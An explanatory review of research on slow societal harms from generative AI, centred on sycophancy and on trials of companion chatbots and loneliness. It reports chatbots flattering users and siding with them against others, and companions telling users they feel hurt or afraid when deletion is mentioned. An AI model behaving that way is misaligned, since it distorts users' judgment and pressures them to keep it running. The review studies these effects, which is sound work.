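# Long-term societal harms from generative AI: disempowerment, disengagement and threats to human flourishing

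## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or software on request. The most widely used is probably ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than 1 billion.

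Much of the debate about the dangers of generative AI concerns events such as accidents or attacks, but some researchers worry about harm that arrives slowly, while the systems work as intended and most users are pleased with them. They fear that people will hand over judgment, withdraw from one another and stop sustaining the knowledge and institutions they share. *The Generative Identity Initiative* (Tran, 2024), an early statement of these fears published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked how chatbots built for social conversation would affect social cohesion. Tran worried that these conversations are frictionless and private. Because nobody else reads the replies a user receives, people may have fewer experiences in common, and a society may lose some of the shared memory that people use to settle disputes. The report listed 27 items for further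 research, which suggests that little was known at the time.

### Three claims

Writers on the subject often fail to separate three claims. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values and shape what happens to them. It can happen to one person in a single situation. For example, a man describes a quarrel with his brother to a chatbot, comes away certain that he was right, and sends a message the chatbot drafted that he would never have written himself. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to humanity as a whole, which they argue could gradually lose influence over its economy, culture and states.

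Disengagement is the withdrawal of time, effort or attention from other people, learning, work or civic life. It usually happens through displacement, when one activity takes up the time for another or removes the occasion for it. For example, a student who would once have knocked on a neighbour's door for help with statistics asks an AI assistant instead, gets a good answer at once, and does not meet the neighbour.

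The claim about flourishing is broader and harder to define. For example, a father who used to invent bedtime stories might now read out ones written by a chatbot. The new stories may well be better, and the child may like them more. If something has been lost, it is that the father no longer invents stories himself.

These can occur separately. The student is not deceived about anything and may understand statistics better than before. The man with the brother may have a full social life. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others unless someone shows how they are connected.

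### Flourishing and the goods at risk

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and his colleague Jonathan Teubner give the fullest account of the flourishing claim in *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (2026). They define flourishing as the degree to which a person's life is good in every respect, and they count the person's surroundings as part of that life. It is an ideal that people approach in some respects and miss in others. To measure it, they use six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The first five are ends in themselves, and financial security is a means to them. Researchers have used a questionnaire with two questions on each domain to score flourishing in many countries.

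Other psychologists use different categories. Carol Ryff's account of psychological well-being, for instance, includes autonomy, which is not among the six. The omission matters here because a person could lose a good deal of control over their own decisions, and none of the twelve questions would measure that loss directly.

VanderWeele and Teubner argue that some activities are part of a good life as well as ways to produce good things. They name reasoning, creativity, relationships, meaning and joy. A person who delegates such an activity may receive its product but gives up the value of doing it. Someone who asks AI for a poem has not written one, even if the poem is better than any they could write. Most people would likewise prefer a present that their spouse chose with care to one that an AI system selected without the spouse's knowledge. Many of AI's benefits, such as faster searches,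 working code and travel itineraries, are means to other ends. If the benefits are mostly means and the threats concern ends, caution is in order. VanderWeele and Teubner go further and propose that developers discontinue companion chatbots, which are chatbots designed or used for an ongoing emotional relationship.

The argument is weaker than it looks because means help people achieve ends. VanderWeele and Teubner themselves mention robotic surgery as a benefit, and health is one of their five ends. Someone who saves an hour on an insurance claim can spend it with friends. The distinction between means and ends also doesn't show how much people gain or lose. An earlier diagnosis may be worth a slight loss of practice in writing letters. And the loss occurs only where AI use replaces the valued activity. A person who asks a chatbot about rhyme schemes and then writes the poem has given up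 nothing. Whether people typically use AI to replace the activity or add to it is an empirical question.

The part of the argument that survives is that instrumental gains tend to show up in figures that somebody already collects. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate, based on experiments on what people would pay, that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it. No comparable figure exists for bedtime stories. Willingness to pay also measures what users think a service is worth to them now, and there are specific reasons to doubt that their present approval reflects their long-term interests.

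### Sycophancy and short-term approval

The argument starts with how developers train chatbots. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then ask people to rate single replies or pick the better of two, and adjust the model to produce the kind of replies that people rate highly. This method assumes that what someone prefers on reading a reply is a good proxy for what will benefit them over time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, calls the narrow reliance on such signals "alignment myopia". For example, a student who receives a finished essay will probably rate the reply highly, but the rating doesn't show whether the student can write an essay months later.

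Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is the best-documented case. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

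They then asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated the replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return, so training on user ratings would have rewarded the sycophancy that distorted their judgment. The non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to its criticism rather than the other chatbot's flattery.

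Giving users a choice does not obviously help. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

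The incentive is strong but limited, because flattery can become obvious enough to embarrass a company. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for excessive sycophancy. A longer horizon is also harder to adopt than it sounds. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos. The designers of these systems moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether users kept coming back. Adopting a longer horizon can also be paternalistic. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may know that it is only comfort, and a developer who withholds it has decided what is good for them.

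### What people use chatbots for

How much these harms matter depends on how people use generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues drew a random sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. About 10% involved tutoring or teaching. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

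A post by the United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, takes the 1.9% as evidence against the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion, since most users treat ChatGPT as a tool. As a description of the average message that is right. There are several reasons not to lean on it too hard:

- The share is small but the total is not. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 50 million.
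- The sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, and it covers only ChatGPT, not dedicated companion apps. VanderWeele and Teubner cite surveys in which a third of American teenagers reported using AI companions for social interaction and relationships.
- *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than ones about translation or image creation. With one message drawn per conversation, long personal exchanges probably count for less than they do in users' lives.
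- An average hides heavy users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), among participants free to choose their subject, casual conversation and small talk took a larger share as usage rose.

The ways people use chatbots are also changing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants mostly treated the chatbot as an adviser or assistant, but that companion use was growing, mainly through voice. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

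The 1.9% figure is mainly relevant to companionship. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by purpose and found that users asked for information or advice in 49% of them and wanted a task done in 40%. Any disempowerment or loss of skill would come through these ordinary requests.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest evidence is a correlation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction. This may reflect self-selection, since people who choose heavy use may already differ from those who do not. Loneliness could lead people to use chatbots more, heavy use could make people lonelier, or something else, such as a recent divorce, could cause both. Following the same people over time shows which change came first, but it does not rule out a shared cause.

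A randomised trial can separate the effect of a chatbot from differences between the people who use it. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so each group has similar numbers of lonely or recently divorced people, and any later difference beyond what chance would explain must come from the treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or had no chatbot. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a gap of about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals.

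The result is evidence only about sycophancy. The study compared two kinds of chatbot, so it provides little evidence about how using a chatbot compares with not using one. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) make the same criticism of the field in *Optimising for Flourishing*, noting that another prominent trial had no group that went without a chatbot. They add that questions about loneliness may miss a slow loss of social skills, because someone can feel content while losing them. The study's three weeks were also too short to show whether an effect grows, levels off or fades. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects may add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is true if the effects last.

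A researcher building a formal model writes down assumptions about how people behave, often as equations, and derives what follows. This can show under what conditions individually sensible choices lead to a bad collective result. The model needs outside evidence before anyone treats it as a forecast, because the derivation cannot establish that the assumptions hold.

Models matter to this debate because trials on individuals can entirely miss externalities, which are effects on others that the person deciding does not bear or count. Suppose 100 students in a hall of residence spend their evenings in a common room and rate their social lives at 7 out of 10. Researchers give a companion chatbot to 50 of them at random. Those 50 stay in their rooms more often and now rate their social lives at 6. The other 50 come down to a half-empty common room and rate theirs at 5. Comparing the two groups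 would suggest that the chatbot raised ratings by one point, even though everyone is worse off than before.

Let W(a, s) be the well-being of a person whose own use is a (1 for a user, 0 for an abstainer) when a share s of the people around them are users. The trial estimates W(1, s) − W(0, s), which here is 6 − 5 = 1. When nobody in the hall was a user, well-being was W(0, 0) = 7, so the harm to the hall is the drop from 7 to 6 for users and to 5 for abstainers. The trial can't measure W(0, 0) because the control group lives in the same hall as the users.

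VanderWeele and Teubner observe that companion chatbots may reduce the chances of relationships even for people who refuse to use them, and that this effect is harder to evaluate. Researchers could randomise whole halls or schools instead of students, which would capture local effects but cost much more. They cannot do the same for a national culture or a body of public knowledge, because there is no second country to use as a control. They could compare a country with its own past, but many other things changed in the same years. A trial that randomises individual students would also miss benefits that spread to non-users, such as having a friend who has become easier to talk to.

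Sceptics hold that the measured effects on individuals are mostly small, short-term and mixed, that most people use chatbots as tools, and that people and institutions adapt to new technology. They argue that anyone who infers societal decline from these effects bears the burden of proof, and should count the benefits people would lose if governments or companies acted on a false alarm.

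## Companion chatbots and loneliness, over minutes, weeks and a year

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. It differs from isolation, which means spending little time with others. People can feel lonely while living with family, or spend most of their time alone without feeling lonely. Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they lack companionship or feel left out. They measure isolation by counting things like meals eaten alone and meetings with friends.

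Some technology leaders have proposed chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, believes that people generally want more company than they have and that chatbots could provide some of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Far more of these users used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT than dedicated companion apps.

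### Relief within minutes

The evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness is strongest over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues, reported five studies, starting with one of app reviews. De Freitas wrote in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, that 4% of ChatGPT's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with as many as 20% for one companion app. The companion apps whose reviews mentioned loneliness most also had the best ratings. This is weak evidence, because people who tried an app and felt no better may have deleted it without writing a review.

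The experiments are more convincing. After a single 15-minute conversation with a companion chatbot, participants felt less lonely, by about as much as participants who had talked to another person. People also tended to underestimate how much the chatbot would help. To find out why it helped, the team varied the chatbot's instructions, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes three of the versions. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness. One that was helpful but showed no empathy reduced it a little, and one that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat reduced it most. In a 2024 working paper with the same title, the team attributed much of this to feeling heard, the sense that a listener has paid attention and understood.

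The longest of the five studies lasted a week. About 1,100 people rated their loneliness each day on a scale of one to 100, and some of them also talked daily to a companion chatbot that the researchers had built. Loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among those who used the chatbot, so the relief did not depend on the novelty of a first conversation. But a rating given on the day of a pleasant conversation mostly reflects how someone feels that day, and a week is too short to show whether people become less lonely in the long term or start seeing their friends less.

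### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia gave the idea a harder test. As Petrova recounts in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026), they recruited 296 first-semester students and randomly assigned each to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted Sam, a chatbot the team had instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and express care. Another group texted a randomly chosen fellow student. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry, so the team could rule out the effect of having a daily routine.

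Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot named Sam, and by the same amount among those who kept a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. Although they got this relief repeatedly, they were still about as lonely as the journal-writers on day 15.

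The human partners had some advantages over the chatbot. Each pair met briefly in the laboratory before texting and attended the same university, so a partner could become a friend or invite the other to a study group. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Most participants were also not very lonely at the start. The trial shows that a well-designed chatbot is a poor substitute for a potential friend among people who have plenty of potential friends nearby, but it is weaker evidence about people who have few.

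In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they perceived on their relationships. The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

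Guingrich and Graziano also looked at anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities such as feelings and consciousness to something that is not human. People who anthropomorphised Replika more reported that it had affected their relationships more, and they mostly described the effect as positive. This is a correlation within the chatbot group, and both measures are self-reports, so people who are enthusiastic about the app may give high answers on both. People who anthropomorphised more did not score significantly differently on the broader questionnaire about social health.

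The best-known of the longer trials is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Over the four weeks, participants on average became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, these changes may have had other causes, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as possibilities.

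The differences between the groups were small. At the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Even these differences call for some caution, because comparing people with equal use undoes some of the balance created by random assignment. The assigned mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. Participants with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, against 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore an unusually keen user of text, while someone who talked for six minutes was average.

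Journalists have more often cited a different result, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), less sociable (−0.05) and more emotionally dependent on it (0.10). But Fang and colleagues let participants choose how much time to spend, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to almost 28. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month that could have made them both lonelier and keener to chat.

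Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied whether the chatbot's warmth matters. They identified a pattern of activity inside an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as professing emotions or showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They then assigned each of 2,028 participants one version and either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

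After a month, people with the friendly versions were no better or worse off than people with the cold ones. Their emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between individuals). Their social health, which combined loneliness with social connection, differed by 0.04, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. Participants who discussed their emotions finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. Participants who discussed emotions for a month fared no differently from these people, while those who discussed policy fared slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. This comparison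 is less secure, however, because they did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation.

The largest trial also had the most negative results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), the economists Louis Fréget, Ariell Reshef and Claudia Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with a generative AI tool of their choice. Osmonbekov gives the sample as 12,365 people, half of them in the treatment group. The treatment group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

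People in the control group continued their usual behaviour, which for some included using AI, according to the trial plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). The trial therefore measures the effect of adding daily personal conversations with AI to ordinary life, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it. The estimate also averages over everyone in the treatment group, including people who ignored the instruction, so the effect on those who followed it was probably larger.

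Fréget and colleagues planned for about 4,000 people in each group at the end of the study, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If answers on the 0–10 life satisfaction scale have a standard deviation of two points, that difference is 0.12 points. With a sample this large, an effect can be statistically significant but too small for most people to notice.

The design has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes. Those who spent a month discussing their feelings with an AI may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, which could have biased their answers. The number of dinners they ate alone is less prone to this bias than a rating of their mood. The trial also had no group that spent the same few minutes a day reflecting on personal matters without AI, so some of the harm may have come from dwelling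 on problems, which keeping a diary could also cause.

### Why the trials disagree

On a quick reading these results range from a substantial benefit to a consistent harm. The table sets out what each trial compared.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 1 week | No companion | Lower |
| Li's student trial | 2 weeks | Journaling, or texting a student | Same as journaling, higher than with a student |
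| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Small differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Higher |

Duration explains part of the contrast between De Freitas's results and the later ones. De Freitas attributed the relief to feeling heard, and Kirk and colleagues found that this feeling wears off. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and it fell fastest with the friendlier versions. The improvement in mood after each conversation with a friendly version also shrank over the month. But the difference between one week and two is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. De Freitas also measured loneliness differently,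 using daily ratings, whereas Li's students filled in a standard questionnaire before and after the study. The students' better moods after texting Sam fit De Freitas's findings quite well.

Differences between the comparison groups explain more. Fang's and Kirk's trials each compared one chatbot experience with another, so their finding of little difference does not contradict the French result. All three studies found slightly worse outcomes when people talked about personal matters, whether the alternative was a free choice of topic, a debate about policy or no assigned conversation. This suggests that the subject of the conversation may matter as much as the chatbot's manner, though in Fang's trial the people with personal topics were also less dependent on ChatGPT.

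Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the trials differ so much in precision. With n people in each of two groups, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference d, in standard deviations, of about

d = 2.8 × √(2/n).

Guingrich and Graziano's Replika study had about 78 people per group, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was d = 0.45. The French study planned for 4,000 per group, which lowers that threshold to d = 0.06. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would almost certainly show up in the French data and would probably go unnoticed in the Replika study, so the two results are compatible with the same small harm. Together, they make a large lasting benefit unlikely for the average person who starts talking to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to.

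All of these trials are limited by random assignment, which replaces people's own choices with the researcher's. People who install a companion app by choice may benefit more from it than recruits do, or may be more vulnerable to it, and the trials cannot show what happens to them.

### People followed outside trials

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries every quarter for 12 months. Participants decided for themselves whether to use chatbots for companionship. Repeated surveys let researchers test both directions of influence. For example, they can check whether someone's use of chatbots for companionship in spring predicts their loneliness in summer, given how lonely they were in spring, and whether loneliness in spring predicts use in summer.

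Both predictions held. Folk told 404 Media that changes in chatbot use had a small effect on later emotional isolation, and that isolation had an effect of similar size on later use. Such a loop could turn small effects into larger ones over time, but Folk advised against calling it a spiral, since other events in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and isolation. Still, the year-long study makes it harder to explain the correlation solely by lonely people turning to chatbots, because earlier use predicted later loneliness even among people who started out equally lonely.

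Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented or imitated characters. Of these users, 237 also donated their chat histories, containing more than 460,000 messages. Only 11.8% of respondents named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described the character they talked to most with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of the donated histories contained at least one companionable conversation. Surveys that rely on people's stated reasons may therefore underestimate companion use considerably.

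More intense use of Character.AI went with higher well-being, but use for companionship went with lower well-being on all three of the study's measures of companionship. On one of those measures, people's stated main purpose, the gap was wider among those who used the service intensely or disclosed more about themselves. Confiding in friends usually goes with feeling better, so confiding in a machine may bring less comfort. People in trouble may also have more to confide. Among the conversations with the most disclosure, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts, so the people having them were probably less happy than other users. Because Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, they could not determine whether the confiding or the unhappiness came first.

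### Do the isolated fare worse?

One argument is that companion chatbots, though sold as a remedy for loneliness, could widen social inequality by helping people who have many friends and harming those who have few. Someone with many friends can use a chatbot as an extra, for example to practise a difficult conversation before seeing people. Isolated people may instead use it in place of the relationships they lack, and so lose the pressure to form any. An average effect near zero could hide both the benefit and the harm.

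Zhang's study doesn't support the unequal-effects argument, which requires companionship use to go with a larger drop in well-being for people with smaller social networks than for others. The researchers tested for this and found no meaningful difference. People with smaller networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents lower well-being among these users as the main finding, but people with smaller networks have lower well-being whether or not they use a chatbot.

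A second test in the same study even points the other way. Let I be how intensely someone uses Character.AI and N the size of their offline network, both in standard deviations from the average. Leaving out the other variables, the estimated relation is

well-being = constant + 0.25 I + 0.51 N − 0.11 I N.

Zhang and colleagues read the last term as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, since the coefficient on N falls from 0.51 to 0.40 when I rises from 0 to 1. The same term means that the coefficient on I is 0.25 − 0.11N, which is 0.36 for someone with a small network (N = −1) and 0.14 for someone with a large one (N = 1). Intense use was therefore more strongly associated with higher well-being among isolated people. Neither reading establishes a cause, and the measure of intensity included a question about how proud people were of using the service, which contented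 people may answer more positively.

Guingrich and Graziano found no support for the unequal-effects argument either. They sorted the Replika group by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures, and the 31 more vulnerable participants did not report greater social effects than the other 47. With groups that small, they could have detected only a large difference. The argument remains plausible, but the data so far do not show the pattern it predicts. A trial that recruited thousands of isolated people could settle it.

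### Why a chatbot might fail to relieve loneliness

Li's team suspects that Sam failed because the students' relationship with it was not reciprocal. They analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy cannot explain the failure. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student. Friends take turns confiding and comforting, and helping someone else may be part of what makes a person feel less alone. However, the trial did not vary reciprocity separately, and the human partners differed from Sam in other ways, such as being able to meet in person.

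If reciprocity is the answer, a company could try to provide it by building a chatbot that appears to need comforting. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists a tendency to make users feel protective as potentially harmful, because users may give time and worry to something that needs neither.

Constant availability is another possible cause. People can turn to a chatbot when their friends are asleep, busy or tired of hearing about the same problem, so they may also turn to it on evenings when a friend would have answered. The extra dinners alone in the French trial fit this idea, as does a Stanford experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which people gave up AI for two weeks. But participants in the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues spent no less time with others, and the people who chatted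 with Replika wanted company more for a while.

Sycophancy may also contribute, since experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim linked it to less willingness to apologise and less satisfaction with other people's company. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making people slightly less inclined to go out or have dinner with someone, which the research plan had listed as one possible mechanism. This explanation is easier to test than most of its kind because it predicts more harm among people who discuss conflicts with an AI that takes their side.

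The last proposed mechanism is that some companions are hard to leave. Knox and colleagues offer a framework for analyzing this, in which they trace a chatbot's trait back to causes such as commercial incentives or training that rewards engagement, and forward to harms such as reduced autonomy or worse human relationships. They count a trait as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison covers companions that are better than nothing but still do avoidable damage.

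One of Knox and colleagues' main examples is the absence of a natural ending. Human relationships fade when people move away or lose interest, but a companion chatbot is always available and remembers the user. Some Replika users say they feel guilty at the thought of deleting their companion, and some companions respond to the prospect with messages saying they are hurt or afraid. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic pet, as an alternative. Some Tamagotchis died of neglect, which upset the children who owned them, but others grew up, found a partner and left. A designer could write a similarly happy ending for a chatbot. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their framework consists mostly of hypotheses, and it includes examples from science fiction. It identifies features worth testing, and lawmakers in China and California have already begun to regulate some of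 them.

The evidence on how many people have trouble leaving companion chatbots is mixed. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group had continued to use the app at all, while 62% of the other group had continued to play word games. Few of Li's students kept texting Sam. An app that most recruits drop within a month is not addictive to people in general. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that reached a similar conclusion. According to the review, people form personally meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the research does not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

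Kirk and colleagues also looked for a minority of users whom the averages might hide. They distinguished liking, measured by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, from wanting, measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended. The two usually move together, but in drug addiction and gambling people can crave something they enjoy less and less. Participants at first found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Even so, sadness at parting and the intention to seek AI companionship in future both rose over the month, and they rose faster with the friendly versions.

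About 23% of participants came to like the AI less while wanting it more. Small changes in ratings would put some people in this category by chance, so the comparison between groups is more informative. The researchers estimated that one more person would show the pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a friendly version instead of political ones with a cold version. They did not find that these versions damaged users' health within the month. The finding matters mainly for what companies choose to build, because attachment and enjoyment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

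### The case for companions

How good a companion chatbot needs to be depends on what a person would have without it. Li's students had thousands of other newcomers around them and could be paired with a classmate. For a woman of 85 who can no longer climb her stairs and whose friends have mostly died, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be television. De Freitas's results suggest that the chatbot would make her feel better for part of each day, and even a quarter of an hour of relief is worth something if her underlying loneliness stays the same.

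A pilot programme in New York offers some evidence about people like her. It reported that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to an AI chatbot. Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group, which is a serious gap because people tend to join such a programme when they are loneliest, and some would have improved anyway. Attention from the programme's staff may also have helped. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot cannot replace the richness of human relationships but still has some value.

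*AI Companions* (2026), a Stanford report by Jeff Hancock, Ryn Linthicum and five colleagues, is the broadest attempt to weigh the benefits of companion chatbots against the risks. It came out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI also attended, so companies with a commercial interest took part. The possible benefits that Hancock and his colleagues list include reduced loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity and support for people who have none elsewhere. They think the same features can produce dependency and isolation, and they treat the net effect as an open question. The workshop participants could not agree on how much intimacy a companion should allow, or on when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

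Linthicum and colleagues argue that companion chatbots should be designed as practice for human relationships, not as replacements for them. The idea is appealing for someone shy, and the Replika trial offers it a little support, since the chatbot group wanted company more during the first two weeks. But that increase did not last until day 21, and it did not measurably improve anyone's social life. Practice also requires some difficulty, and a chatbot that never gets bored, takes offence or has a bad day leaves out much of what a shy person needs to rehearse.

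## Two weeks without AI assistants

Companionship makes up a small share of chatbot use, so most users would have little to worry about if it were the only use that made people lonelier. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, tests whether using AI assistants for ordinary tasks also harms people socially.

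Earlier trials, such as the four-week one by Fang and colleagues, mostly told people to use a chatbot and measured what changed. Zhao's team instead paid regular users to stop, as economists had already done with Facebook. According to Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026), AI assistants were common by the time the team planned the study, and Zhao wanted to understand the effects of sustained use. A trial that introduces people to a chatbot covers only their first weeks of use.

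### How the experiment worked

Between May and July 2026, the researchers recruited 625 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it and was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection.

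The team randomly assigned 306 participants to abstain from AI assistants for 14 days and a control group of 319 to abstain for one day. The control group had to abstain briefly to make the study's purpose harder to guess. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the team also relied on participants to report any lapses. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% abstained completely.

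### How large the effect was

Loneliness fell more in the group that gave up AI for the full two weeks than in the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The group without AI also met more people in person and spent more time socialising, and both differences were statistically significant. Their emotional state and general well-being did not improve significantly.

Here β is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. Most people would not notice an effect of this size, which would move someone in the middle of 100 people ranked by loneliness about four places towards the less lonely end. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the break had no effect.

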